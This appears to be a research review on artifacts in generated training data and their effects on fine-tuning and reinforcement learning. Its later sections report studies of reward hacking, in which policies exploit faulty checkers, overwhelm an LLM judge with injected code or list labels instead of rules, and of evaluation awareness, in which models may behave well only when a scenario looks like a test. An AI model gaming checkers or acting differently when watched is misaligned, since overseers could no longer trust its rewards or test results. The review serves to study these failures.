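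To find out where the cues lie, researchers changed the responses in various ways and trained a new classifier on each version. The scores in the table show how much information about the source survives each change, but not which cues the original classifier used.

| Version of the responses | Five chat models (chance 20%) | Four smaller models (chance 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% | 96.3% |
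| Prompt asks for one paragraph of at most 100 words | not tested | 93.0% |
| Prompt asks for plain text without formatting | not tested | 91.4% |
| Punctuation and formatting removed | 95.1% | 93.8% |
| Punctuation and formatting removed, words shuffled | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| Punctuation and formatting removed, letters shuffled | 39.1% | 38.6% |
| Formatting kept, all other text replaced by a placeholder | 73.1% | 77.7% |
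| Reworded by another model | 91.4% | 92.2% |
| Translated into Chinese by another model | 91.8% | 92.7% |
| Summarised in one paragraph by another model | 58.1% | 57.5% |

A classifier that sees only formatting can identify which model wrote a response about three times in four. Removing the formatting barely lowers its accuracy, because word choice carries most of the same information. Even common words help distinguish the models. Claude used "the", "and", "to" and "of" much less often than the other chat models. ChatGPT favoured "certainly", "such as" and "overall", while Claude favoured "according to" and "based on". Using only the first token of a response, a classifier was about 50 per cent accurate on both the chat models and the smaller instruction-tuned ones.

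The scores after rewording and translation are more surprising, because another model has replaced the original words. Sun and colleagues conclude that the content differs, and when they used a language model to compare responses, it described ChatGPT's as more detailed and Claude's as more concise. But a reworded or translated text can keep the original's length, layout and order of points, so these scores don't isolate differences in meaning. Accuracy fell to about 58 per cent after summarising, which removes more of that structure. This is still well above chance, so the models probably do differ partly in what they include.

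Sampling settings, which control how a model picks each next word from its predicted probabilities, left much weaker traces. When a classifier had to tell apart two of four common sampling methods, all applied to Llama-3.1-8B, it was right at most 59.6 per cent of the time, where chance is 50 per cent. It also had to distinguish between five temperatures from 0 to 1, where higher temperatures make word choices more random, and was right 37.9 per cent of the time. That is nearly double the 20 per cent expected by chance, though Sun and colleagues call it only marginally better. Even so, a developer who varies only the temperature will probably get data that still has one model's characteristic patterns.

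Different models also share habits. In a further experiment, Sun and colleagues added a sixth model, Phi-4. They left out one model at a time, trained a classifier on the other five, and had it assign each of the missing model's responses to one of the five. It assigned 82.8 per cent of Grok's responses to ChatGPT. This is another reason to be cautious about a good score on a held-out generator, although it doesn't measure how similar the two models are, because the classifier had to pick one of the five.

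In preference pairs from two fixed generators, these source cues are also label-linked.

### Artifacts in posts, conversations and labels

Comparisons with human data have turned up artifacts that counting words would miss. Das and colleagues examined a dataset in which GPT-4 was given human social media posts and wrote a similar post for each. GPT-4's posts tended to be more formal and more metaphorical than the originals, and its positive posts expressed joy more often. In longer texts, they found that the way sentences and paragraphs connect varies less between news, reviews and debates in machine-written texts than in human ones.

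In simulated conversations, two language models playing assigned roles, such as a user and an assistant, sometimes swap roles partway through. Das and colleagues rarely found this in the first six messages. Conversations with a swap had 20.1 messages on average, compared with 14.4 across the dataset, and the rate of swapping differed up to tenfold between the occupations assigned to the simulated user. A swap can reveal that a conversation is synthetic, but swaps become more likely as a conversation goes on, so checking only the opening messages is unreliable.

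Labels can have artifacts even when people wrote the text. Das and colleagues asked several models to label subjective material, such as possibly offensive posts, in the role of different crowd workers. ChatGPT's labels varied less than the human ones and rarely matched the minority view. A dataset labelled this way understates how much people disagree. A partial-input baseline might not reveal this, because the problem is missing disagreement rather than a feature of the text.

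### Evidence that training passes the artifacts on

Proebsting and Poliak caution that it is unclear how much the giveaway words harm a model that sees the whole input. They cite earlier work in which inference models still used the premise, even though the models could have scored well without it. To find out whether a model has picked up an artifact, researchers have to train the model and examine its behaviour.

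Sun and colleagues tested whether models pick up writing habits from generated data. They fine-tuned two base models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, on the same conversations written by ChatGPT. A classifier could tell the two models' responses apart 96.5 per cent of the time before this training and 59.8 per cent of the time afterwards, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance. They also fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-7B on responses from either Llama or Gemma, and a classifier could tell the copies' responses apart 98.9 per cent of the time.

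This is strong evidence that a model inherits its generator's habits, but it doesn't show that the model has learned a shortcut. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce the training responses, including their style, and the model could have learned the content equally well.

Classifiers are a better place to look for shortcuts, because they output a label rather than a copy of the text. In *Synthetic Artifact Auditing*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to detect whether a model had been trained on generated data. They use "artifact" to mean the trained model itself. They trained hundreds of small classifiers to judge the sentiment of film reviews, sort news by topic or detect spam, some on human text only and others on generated text or a mixture. They gave each classifier 200 generated texts and measured its average confidence in the correct label. Those trained on at least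 some generated text tended to be more confident, and a simple threshold on this average identified them with 86.8 per cent accuracy, where chance is 50.

Wu, Yang and colleagues think this happens because a generator writes each example to fit a given label, which makes the example unusually typical of its class. In two-dimensional plots of the texts, the classes separated more clearly as the share of generated data rose. The classifiers seem to have learned features that are stronger in generated text than in human text. However, greater confidence on familiar-looking text doesn't show which features they learned, and a classifier could become more confident without using a rule that fails elsewhere.

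The study also shows that accuracy can easily hide such a difference. Wu, Yang and colleagues chose their generation prompts so that classifiers trained on generated data performed about as well on human text as those trained on human data. The best confidence measure they found for human test texts, based on the classifier's uncertainty across all labels, identified 93.2 per cent of classifiers correctly when the alternative to human training data was purely generated data, but only 67.5 per cent when it was a mixture of the two. Generated test texts worked nearly as well for mixtures as for purely generated data.

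Das and colleagues found signs of harm when only the labels were generated. In one dataset, people and GPT-3 each judged which of two sentences was more positive or more negative. GPT-3's choices correlated with a crude rule that picks the sentence with the strongest emotional words, while the human choices did not. Das and colleagues then trained one small reward model on the human judgements and another on GPT-3's. The model trained on human judgements matched new human judgements 49 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model trained on GPT-3's. On a separate set of question-answer pairs, the figures were 80 and 69 per cent.

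The models trained on machine judgements predicted new machine judgements well, with 66 and 75 per cent accuracy. This is consistent with a reward model that had learned to count emotional words. But machine judgements differ from human ones, so a model that learned them perfectly by any rule would still disagree with people. Nobody tested whether swapping the emotional words would change the reward model's choice.

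A second experiment by Das and colleagues has the same difficulty. They trained classifiers on either human or generated posts to recognise social qualities of a text, such as fun or conflict. The classifiers trained on generated posts did worse on human posts, and the loss was greatest for the qualities where generated and human posts differed most in features such as sadness or metaphor. The correlation between difference and loss was 0.75 to 0.81 for four features, but Das and colleagues had selected the features with the largest differences, and they call for a larger study. Their clearest case of training passing on an artifact is the missing minority views. A classifier trained on ChatGPT's labels leaned further towards the majority labels than its training data did.

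### A shortcut that generated data did not strengthen

Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, tested more directly whether trained models rely on artifacts, and did not find what they expected. They chose a shortcut that earlier research had found in natural language inference models, which tend to answer "entailment" if every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. If the premise is "The judge thanked the lawyer and left", this answer is right for the hypothesis "The judge thanked the lawyer" but wrong for "The lawyer thanked the judge". HANS, a test set built to expose such shortcuts, contains many examples where word overlap leads to the wrong answer.

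They expected a generator to repeat this pattern more often than people do, so training on its output would raise a model's score on ordinary examples and lower it on HANS. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-2-7B on MultiNLI to write new inference examples, and it produced about 1.8 million. They fine-tuned other copies as classifiers on between 0 and 391,722 MultiNLI examples, to represent models at different stages of training. They then trained these classifiers further on up to 73,080 generated examples. For comparison, they trained others on the same number of original examples, or of generated examples selected to make the shortcut perfectly reliable.

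The predicted pattern appeared clearly in only one case, the classifier that had started with 20,000 original examples. The classifier that had started with the full dataset also got noticeably worse on HANS, but its accuracy didn't fall steadily as the amount of generated data grew. In most settings, original examples helped more or hurt less on HANS than generated ones, but the gap was smaller than Zhang and Pavlick had feared. The experiment could have detected a strong effect, since the deliberately biased examples drove accuracy towards zero on the HANS examples where the words overlap but the answer isn't entailment.

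Their own counts of overlapping words suggest why the ordinary generated data did so little. The following figures come from those counts.

| | Original MultiNLI | Generated examples |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all examples where every hypothesis word appears in the premise | 0.6% | 1.5% |
| Share of those examples with the label "entailment" | 90% | 92% |

The generator more than doubled how often the cue appeared, but barely changed how well it predicted the label. The cue still appeared in only 1.5 per cent of examples, so relying on it could not reduce the average training error by much, and training put little pressure on the classifier to rely on it more. In the biased set, by contrast, the cue appeared in every entailment example, a third of the data, and predicted the label perfectly.

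The result is therefore weak evidence about artifacts that are common in generated data. "Swimming" appears in about 12 per cent of the hypotheses that GPT-4 wrote for Proebsting and Poliak, roughly eight times as often as full word overlap in Zhang and Pavlick's generated examples. HANS tests three rules about word overlap and sentence structure, so it would not detect a model that had learned to answer "contradiction" whenever a hypothesis mentions swimming. Zhang and Pavlick also fine-tuned their generator on human examples, so its output was probably closer to those examples than a prompted chat model's would be. They acknowledge that they studied one task and one small model, and that developers often mix generated and original data in a single run, where the outcome could differ.

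### Errors written into reasoning

An attempt to teach models to correct themselves provides a stronger case of dependence on generated data. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) started with correct step-by-step solutions to four-digit multiplications and small Sudoku puzzles. In a fifth of the solutions, a script replaced one to four steps with mistakes. For example, it added a carry to 9872 + 86380, giving 106252 instead of 96252. Each mistake was followed by the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and then the correct step. The researchers trained three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to write the admission and the correction. They excluded the wrong steps from the training loss so that the models would not learn to make mistakes.

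The script's mistakes were realistic, at least for multiplication. Wu, Kapur and colleagues had modelled them on errors that trained models make. To check the match, they took 100 solutions in which a model had made an error, had the script generate 10,000 candidate errors for the same step, and looked for the model's exact error among them. The candidates included 95.3 per cent of the errors from Qwen2.5, 99.0 per cent for Gemma 3 and 96.0 per cent for Llama 3.2. For Qwen2.5, the script gave the exact error a probability above 15 per cent in about 70 of the 100 cases.

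After training, the models handled the script's mistakes well but their own much less well. Wu, Kapur and colleagues tested this by cutting off solutions just after the first error and having the trained model continue. The models' own errors came from a version of each model trained only on correct solutions. In Sudoku, Qwen2.5 recognised 94 per cent of the script's errors but only 8 per cent of its own. In multiplication, Gemma 3 recognised 83 per cent of the script's errors and 20 per cent of its own. Qwen2.5 did best in multiplication, where it recognised 78 per cent of its own errors, but it corrected only 40 per cent of them, compared with 99 per cent of the script's.

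The effect on final answers was correspondingly small. Multiplication accuracy rose by less than 5 percentage points. Sudoku accuracy rose by about 10 points for Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, but did not rise for Gemma 3. Giving the admission and correction steps more weight in training made no real difference, and in most cases neither did raising the sampling temperature.

One possible explanation is that checking a multiplication step is about as hard as doing it, so a model that got the step wrong would also fail to notice the error. Wu, Kapur and colleagues added Sudoku for this reason, since checking a move only means comparing it with the row, column and box. Recognition also collapsed on Sudoku, so difficulty in checking can't be the whole explanation. They attribute the failure to context. The script can produce nearly every error a model makes, but it inserts errors at random points, whereas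 a model's own errors occur at particular steps for particular reasons.

These results don't show what the models learned from the script's errors, but they are consistent with a shortcut. An error inserted at random is usually a step that the model would not have written itself, so a model could learn to admit a mistake whenever it assigns the previous step a low probability. That rule would catch most of the script's errors but miss most of the model's own, because a model tends to write steps that it assigns a high probability. In a quarter of the cases where Qwen2.5 failed to correct its own multiplication error, it repeated the wrong step, which suggests that it still assigned that step a high probability. If the models did learn this shortcut, improbability is an artifact of the injection script that correlates with the label, and comparing the errors alone would not reveal it.

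Wu, Kapur and colleagues did not test this explanation and leave the mechanism open. They suggest that a model might learn to detect an error without learning to use that signal to change its calculation. This would explain why models recognised more errors than they corrected, but not why recognition fell. Some of the drop could also reflect a lack of skill, because a model's own errors come from problems that are hard for it, while the script's come from all problems alike. Inserting the script's errors at the steps where the model goes wrong would control for this difference. Comparing inserted errors that are likely under the model with ones that are unlikely would test the shortcut.

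In early trials, language models prompted to write the errors often announced that they were making a mistake, which reveals the label even more plainly than the script does, or made unnatural-looking mistakes. Wu, Kapur and colleagues conclude that the errors used in supervised training must match a model's own errors very closely, and that this helps explain why reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, succeeds. However, they report no reinforcement learning on these two tasks, so the comparison rests on results from elsewhere.

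## What happens when reinforcement learning runs on generated tasks?

In reinforcement learning, a policy learns from its own attempts rather than a generator's writing, so it doesn't directly inherit the artifacts of that writing. But a generator may still have supplied the tasks or the checker that scores the attempts, and reinforcement learning exposes flaws in these more than imitation does. Supervised training can teach only the regularities in its examples, whereas a policy in reinforcement learning tries things that nobody wrote down, and training makes whatever earns reward more common. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) describes checkers for programming tasks that run only the tests the policy can see, or that accept printed output as evidence of correctness. Either kind can reward code that doesn't do what the task asks, even if no training example contains such code.

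### From a lucky attempt to a habit

Many of the experiments below use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a close variant. The policy makes several attempts at the same task, and the checker gives each attempt a reward $r_i$, usually 1 or 0. Training then computes each attempt's advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Attempts with a positive advantage become more likely, and attempts with a negative one become less likely.

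The policy has to trigger a flaw by chance before training can reinforce it. If it does so in 1 per cent of attempts, and each training step covers 64 tasks with eight attempts each, about five tasks per step will include an attempt that triggers the flaw. If it does so once in a million attempts, the first such attempt will take about 2,000 steps on average, and many training runs are shorter than that.

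Training then reinforces the exploit. Suppose one attempt in eight exploits the flaw and the other seven fail without using it. The exploiting attempt has an advantage of about 2.6 and each of the others about −0.4, the same values as if it had been a rare correct solution.

The trick can then dominate quite suddenly. If each step multiplied the odds of using it by 1.2 (an invented figure), its share of attempts would rise from 0.1 to 3 per cent in 19 steps, to half in 38 and to more than 97 per cent in 58. A developer who inspected a few dozen attempts in the first 19 steps would probably see nothing wrong. Once all eight attempts at a task earn the reward, every advantage is zero, so the policy learns nothing more from that task, including the intended skill.

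*Gaia2* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for agents, reports a case of reward hacking that nobody had deliberately planted. During reinforcement learning on search tasks, an agent learned to insert increasingly complex code into its final action. The code overwhelmed the language model that judged part of the result, and the judge accepted wrong answers. Adding a style check stopped this in later runs.

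A policy can also learn to cheat from generated training data instead of discovering how on its own. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty checkers, describes an experiment in which six models first imitated another model's solutions, only 1.2 per cent of which contained cheating. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true reward collapsed. Two of eight models that skipped the imitation also learned to cheat, but their true reward only levelled off. The imitation therefore seems to have made the cheating more damaging, but there is little sign that it made cheating more common.

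### A cue that earns nothing

A policy can also learn a habit that earns no extra reward, such as the needless web searches that Yang and colleagues observed. They added cues by hand to existing questions, 500 factual and 500 mathematical. In each training run, a cue appeared on every question of one kind and on none of the other. They tested six cues, training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for 30 steps in a single run for each cue.

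The table shows how many percentage points each cue added to the rate of wrong tool use when the cue appeared on the other kind of question. The first test set comes from the same source as the training questions, and the second comes from a different source.

| Cue | Training questions that carried it | Wrong tool | First test set | Second test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index tag | Factual | Search on maths | +19.9 | +39.2 |
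| "Reference" tag | Factual | Search on maths | +7.7 | +20.1 |
| Answer-format instruction | Factual | Search on maths | +21.7 | +9.5 |
| Notebook header | Maths | Python on factual | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| "Code" tag | Maths | Python on factual | +0.7 | +3.8 |
| Python script header | Maths | Python on factual | +5.2 | +4.6 |

The agents learned all three search cues and apparently none of the code cues. The script header did have an effect, but it was almost the same on an agent that had never seen a cue in training (+4.1 and +5.3). When Yang and colleagues removed the search cues from the maths questions, the search rate was at most 2.7 per cent, so a test without the cue would have missed the habit.

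They also moved the cues to the other kind of question during training. Code cues on factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points, and search cues on maths questions raised needless Python use by at most 2.2 points.

The habit can form without bringing any extra reward because "search when the question is factual" and "search when the tag appears" lead to the same actions on every training question, so training reinforces both. Training also doesn't penalise a needless search when the final answer is right.

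Yang and colleagues propose that the agent learns to link a cue to a tool only if it is learning to use the tool well and the cue's meaning suits the tool. During training, accuracy rose from about 45 to 75 per cent on factual questions but stayed between 45 and 50 per cent on maths. This fits the loop described above, since the agent can't learn to link a cue to a behaviour that training isn't reinforcing. However, search was the only tool the agent learned to use well, so the evidence for the first condition is a comparison between two tasks.

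The strength of the correlation also mattered. Yang and colleagues varied how often the answer-format cue appeared with factual questions. At 80 per cent or more, the cue raised searches on the harder maths questions by 11.7 to 21.7 points; at 70 per cent or less, it raised them by no more than 2.1. If other cues had a similar threshold, many artifacts would be too weak to do harm.

To remedy this, Yang and colleagues used a language model to judge whether each tool call was necessary, and the agent lost 0.5 of its reward for each unnecessary one. Needless searches on maths fell to 0.3 per cent or less. They report this only for maths, so it is unclear whether the agent still searched when a factual question required it.

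### Checkers with planted errors

The reward in that experiment was correct about what it measured. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied what happens when the checker makes mistakes. It can accept a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a right one (a false negative). Either error can be random, which means it is unrelated to what the policy wrote, or systematic, which means it depends on some property of the output. A policy can learn to trigger or avoid only systematic errors.

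They used a program that generates sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Because the right answers are known, they could train a policy with a faulty checker and still track the policy's true accuracy. The table gives the percentage of new problems that each of two models answered correctly after training, averaged over repeated attempts.

| Checker used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Course of training |
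|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 | |
| Correct | 85.6 | 93.5 | Normal |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 | Delayed |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 | Delayed |
| Rejects right answers that contain a formatting marker | 85.2 | 93.0 | Delayed |
| Rejects right answers that lack the marker | 85.1 | 84.6 | Delayed |
| Accepts answers within 10 per cent of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 | Levelled off |
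| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 | Levelled off |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 | Collapsed |

The marker is the code that opens a displayed formula in LaTeX, a typesetting language. One checker withheld reward for right answers that used it, and another withheld reward for right answers that didn't. Neither rewarded the marker alone, so a policy still had to do the arithmetic. Even a checker that rejected every answer in English only delayed training. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo inserted repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers.

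False positives did more damage because they reward wrong answers. When the checker accepted near misses, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer by about step 50, so there was almost no difference in reward to learn from. The two keywords also earned reward whether or not the answer was right. With "Certainly", the policy started with the word and then did mostly correct arithmetic, but with "python", it wrote code it could not run and made up the output. For example, it gave −33.054 for the sum above, whose correct answer is 79.637.

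Egashira and colleagues explain the difference with a quantity they call conditional advantage. For a trigger $t$, they collect the set $S_t$ of outputs that contain it and average the advantages that a correct checker would have assigned:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t} A^{*}(y)$$

A positive conditional advantage means that outputs with the trigger phrase are right more often than other attempts at the same problems. The researchers then trained separate policies, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four examples show how conditional advantage interacts with the phrase's initial frequency.

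| Phrase that earned reward | Share of outputs at the start | Conditional advantage | Final true reward (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

The last two phrases have nearly the same conditional advantage but opposite outcomes. "Let me verify" was rarer and disappeared as the policy learned to do the sums. "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the policy ended up repeating the prompt without answering. The most dangerous flaws are therefore those the policy already triggers fairly often while getting the task wrong.

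A flaw in the checker does no harm if the policy never triggers it, so a checker that ruins training for one policy can be harmless for another. Egashira and colleagues repeated the "python" experiment with a Qwen2.5 model that had already been trained to follow instructions. The model never wrote "python" during training and learned about as well as with a correct checker.

The checker's error rate before training also does not predict the outcome. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer mistakes at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but the policies trained with it ended up worse.

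The trick's reliability also mattered. When "python" earned reward only 80 per cent of the time, training was much slower but didn't fully collapse, and at 50 per cent the policies didn't exploit it. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a low conditional advantage, but that can't be the whole reason, because conditional advantage depends on the correct checker, not on how often the faulty one rewards the trick. A trick that works half the time also earns more reward than honest attempts that start out about 20 per cent accurate. Perhaps the policies' arithmetic improved before the trick could spread.

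Using a correct checker on one step in ten turned most of the levelling-off into a delay, but preventing the collapse required using it on half the steps. In most cases the policy kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct working.

Results were similar across three random seeds and in a model with 32 billion parameters. But every error was planted, and the task was simple arithmetic. A real checker may have several faults at once, and these may depend on the task as well as the answer.

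### Whether the policy can find the error

Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude from the wider literature that the harm depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce the error.

Frequent random errors in the rewards can do little harm. In one study, a policy trained with the rewards flipped for 40 per cent of the questions reached 72.0 per cent on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9 per cent without flipping. Policies also fail to exploit some natural flaws. Weak tests for simple programming problems raised the measured reward by 8.4 points without affecting accuracy on new problems, and the share of wrong programs that passed didn't grow over 800 steps.

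Rare flaws can be worse if the policy finds them. One judge model tended to approve answers that opened like reasoning, and after a policy was trained against it, 94 per cent of the policy's outputs consisted of "Thought Process:". With another judge, 5 of 10 runs that differed only in their random seed collapsed, mostly into empty answers. Whether a run fails can therefore depend on whether the policy happens to find a flaw.

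Checkers that test too little create a similar problem. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) examines logic tasks in which a model should infer a general rule from labelled examples, but the checker tests only whether the labels are correct. Models trained this way often listed the labels one by one instead of giving a rule. According to Gupta and Joshi, one model did this on up to 74 per cent of the hard tasks.

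An error that the policy can't exploit may still reduce its accuracy. When researchers replaced correct answers with a model's wrong answers, accuracy fell by 1.5 points with 10 per cent of the answers replaced and by 9.8 points with all of them replaced. This may be the most relevant case for generated tasks, because the generator often writes the answer key as well as the question.

The survey does not independently confirm the controlled experiments, because Gupta and Joshi took the distinction between random and systematic errors from Egashira and colleagues and then sorted the other studies by it. The reasoning also risks being circular, since the usual evidence that a policy could exploit an error is that it did. Conditional advantage and initial frequency can help predict exploitation in advance, but calculating conditional advantage requires a correct checker. The evidence is also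 narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that train a policy use a Qwen model and most of the tasks are mathematical.

### When synthetic targets are easier to predict

Reward can also rise on generated data when the checker has no fault. In *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?*, an undated post from a Stanford project, Wu and Khatua describe a month spent training models to imitate Reddit users. They trained one model on 10,000 generated replies to posts and another on about 10,000 replies from real users, with the same GRPO algorithm and computing budget. The reward was BERTScore, which measures how similar a model's reply is to the target reply. This reward rose steadily on the generated replies but barely moved on the real ones.

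To find out why, they measured how probable each kind of reply was under Qwen3-8B, which had seen neither dataset. Their measure was the average log-probability per token, which is higher for less surprising text. Replies from GPT-4o-mini fell in the same high range as Qwen3-8B's own, while the real replies covered a wider, lower range. Wu and Khatua conclude that different language models assign high probability to the same narrow range of text, and that training on synthetic data teaches a model to stay within that range rather than to simulate people.

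Another possible explanation is that the synthetic targets are more predictable. In one example, a post asked whether social media and politics are ruining your life. The generated replies agreed or disagreed for much the same reasons, whereas real users also mocked the question, wrote emotionally or analysed how the platform works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are five kinds of reply and a model earns 1 for matching the target's kind and 0 otherwise. If real users choose all five equally often, no policy can average more than 0.2. If the generator picks one kind 90 per cent of the time, a policy can climb from 0.2 to 0.9 by learning which kind that is. The reward curves would then look like those in the trial without either policy exploiting a flaw in the similarity measure.

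The log-probabilities are consistent with both readings. They show that generated text is more predictable, but not what the policy learned from it. The readings also overlap, because if replies are predictable due to the generator's narrow range, that narrowness is itself an artifact, and a policy can raise its reward by matching it without becoming a better simulator of real users. As Wu and Khatua describe it, though, the trial doesn't establish that the policy failed to improve. They compared each model's reward on its own kind of data and only suggest that the synthetic gains may not carry over to real users.

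The direct test would score the model trained on generated replies against real replies. It would also help to measure the similarity between two real users' replies to the same post, and between two generated replies to the same post. If the real replies were hardly alike, a flat reward curve would be due more to the limits of the similarity measure than to a failure of training.

### Broken tasks and exploitable tasks

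Generated environments for agents can go wrong in more ways than a generated sum or reply, because the pages, database, task and checker all have to agree. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had language models generate 500 websites, including shops, banks and health services, with 6,842 tasks in total. An automatic search found a way to complete only 48.6 per cent of the tasks. The figure was similar for samples checked with a separately written search program (46.1 per cent) and for samples the researchers replayed by hand (44.8 per cent).

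One task was to buy a wireless mouse for under $30. The price was $24.99 in the product list but $34.99 on the product page. The "Add to cart" button changed the page without adding anything to the stored cart, and no button could place the order. Each page looked plausible by itself, but no policy could have completed the purchase.

These tasks are broken, meaning the intended behaviour can't succeed, but that doesn't make them exploitable, which would require some unintended behaviour to earn the reward. If the checker correctly rejects every attempt at a broken task, all the advantages in GRPO are zero, and the task wastes computing time without reinforcing unintended behaviour. The figure of 48.6 per cent therefore doesn't measure how many tasks a policy could cheat on.

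A task can be both impossible and misleadingly rewarded if the reward includes credit for partial progress. Zhang and colleagues give 1 for completing a task and up to 0.5 for progress towards it, so a policy can earn some reward on an impossible task. They found that adding progress rewards to the unrepaired websites produced more failures in which the policy scored above 0.8 of the possible progress without completing the task. Their count probably understates the overlap, because they set aside every failure on an impossible task before looking for misleading rewards.

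The researchers also compared ways of measuring the progress of partly trained policies during a task. A measure based on visible activity gave high scores for clicking and typing that achieved nothing. A language model judging the pages overrated attempts where the page looked right but the database was wrong. Conditions checked directly against the database predicted success much better. The policies had not been trained against the two weaker measures, and such training could have made those measures even less reliable.

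Repairing the websites raised the share of tasks with a working solution to 94.8 per cent. On three outside benchmarks, policies trained on unrepaired websites succeeded on 12.4, 29.6 and 38.9 per cent of tasks. Policies trained on repaired websites, with a reward only for completion, succeeded on 14.7, 37.2 and 48.5 per cent. The first difference is within the margin of error, but the other two are substantial.

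Most quality control checks for broken tasks. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of generated environments, describes filters that test whether an environment runs and whether the task can be completed, but an exploitable task can pass both tests. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026), the same generated program confirms that a task can be completed and later serves as the reward, so an error in how it represents the task could affect both the check and the reward.

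A stricter checker may wrongly fail successful attempts instead of wrongly passing failed ones. *Agent World Model* (2026) describes a generated task in which the agent succeeded without changing the database, so a checker that looked only for changes would have failed it. In another task, the agent filed a session under the wrong event, and a judge given only the successful tool calls could have passed it. The paper proposes giving the judge both evidence from the database and the agent's actions.

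*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) measured this trade-off on programming tasks whose tests accepted wrong solutions. When language models wrote extra tests to close the gaps, 61.9 per cent of the new tests rejected the known correct solution, so adding them would have broken the tasks. Running each new test on the correct solution catches this mistake. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) includes a similar safeguard. One model looks for ways to cheat, a second patches the checker, and a third confirms that legitimate solutions still pass. Existing benchmarks, whose checkers are typically written by hand, also need this hardening, since frontier models could cheat on 16 per cent of 1,968 existing tasks.

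## Do models act differently when a scenario looks generated?

Developers teach and test good behaviour partly in generated scenarios, such as a simulated user asking for help with fraud. If all these scenarios contain signs that they were generated, a model that behaves well only when it sees those signs fits the training data as well as a model that always behaves well, and the tests can't distinguish the two.

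The second rule is more complicated because the model has to recognise generated scenarios and behave differently in real ones. By Marty and colleagues' reasoning, a model should therefore learn the simpler rule unless other training favours different behaviour in real-looking situations, as users' ratings did in the "Actually" example. A model might also learn to behave well only in situations that resemble its safety training, and fall back on habits from other data elsewhere, without learning an explicit exception.

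Suppose a model misbehaves at a rate $a$ when it takes a situation for a test and at a rate $b$ when it takes it for real. It takes a share $p_{\text{test}}$ of test scenarios for tests, and a share $p_{\text{real}}$ of real situations. If the situations are otherwise alike, the test understates the real rate of misbehaviour by

$$(p_{\text{test}} - p_{\text{real}})(b - a)$$

In an invented example, if the shares were 60 and 5 per cent, $a$ was 2 per cent and $b$ was 10 per cent, the measured rate of misbehaviour would be 5.2 per cent, but the real rate would be 9.6 per cent. The test would be accurate if the model couldn't tell tests from real use, or if it acted the same way in both.

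The risk depends on whether models can tell when a scenario is a test, whether they do so without prompting, and whether their behaviour changes as a result. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is in a test "evaluation awareness". Looking like a test differs slightly from looking generated, because a real request for something harmful can also look like a test.

### Telling audits from real use

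Much of the evidence comes from Petri, an open-source testing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025. A researcher writes a seed instruction describing the behaviour to probe. A language model called the auditor then invents a scenario, plays the user and makes up the results of any tool calls by the model being tested, called the target. Another model scores the transcript.

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, tested whether a model could pick out such audits. They paired each audit with real sessions from the programming tool Claude Code and asked a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was more realistic. In their main experiment, the auditor asked the target to fix a bug without modifying the tests, one of which no correct code could pass. Across 50 such audits, the judge ranked the audit as more realistic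 in 4.6 per cent of comparisons (the realism win rate).

They then gave the auditor a library of real system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model), tool definitions and codebases to copy or adapt. The win rate rose to 32.8 per cent. In its written reasoning, the judge was much less likely to call the audit "too clean". It cited inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because the auditor had to keep track of a more complicated environment. Some of the codebases matched the scenarios closely, and less relevant ones made the audits slightly less realistic.

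Real material helped less when the scenario itself was suspicious. In another audit, the target learned that a newer model was about to replace it and could prevent its own shutdown. Even with the library, the win rate was near zero. Rewriting the seed instruction to be more detailed and plausible raised the win rate to 15.0 per cent without the library and 19.3 per cent with it.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) distinguishes two sources of suspicion. Environment-driven cues, such as implausible users or inconsistent tool results, are clearly artifacts and mostly avoidable. Task-driven cues, such as unusual authority or access to sensitive information, often give the model an opportunity to misbehave, so they are not clearly artifacts, and removing them would change the test.

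Realistic wording did not make whole conversations realistic. Researchers showed a base model, Llama 3.1 405B, many real user prompts with a short description of each, so that it could write new prompts from descriptions. They gave this generator to a Petri auditor testing for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The win rate for the opening prompt rose from 23 to 47 per cent, which is close to chance, but the win rate for whole audits did not improve.

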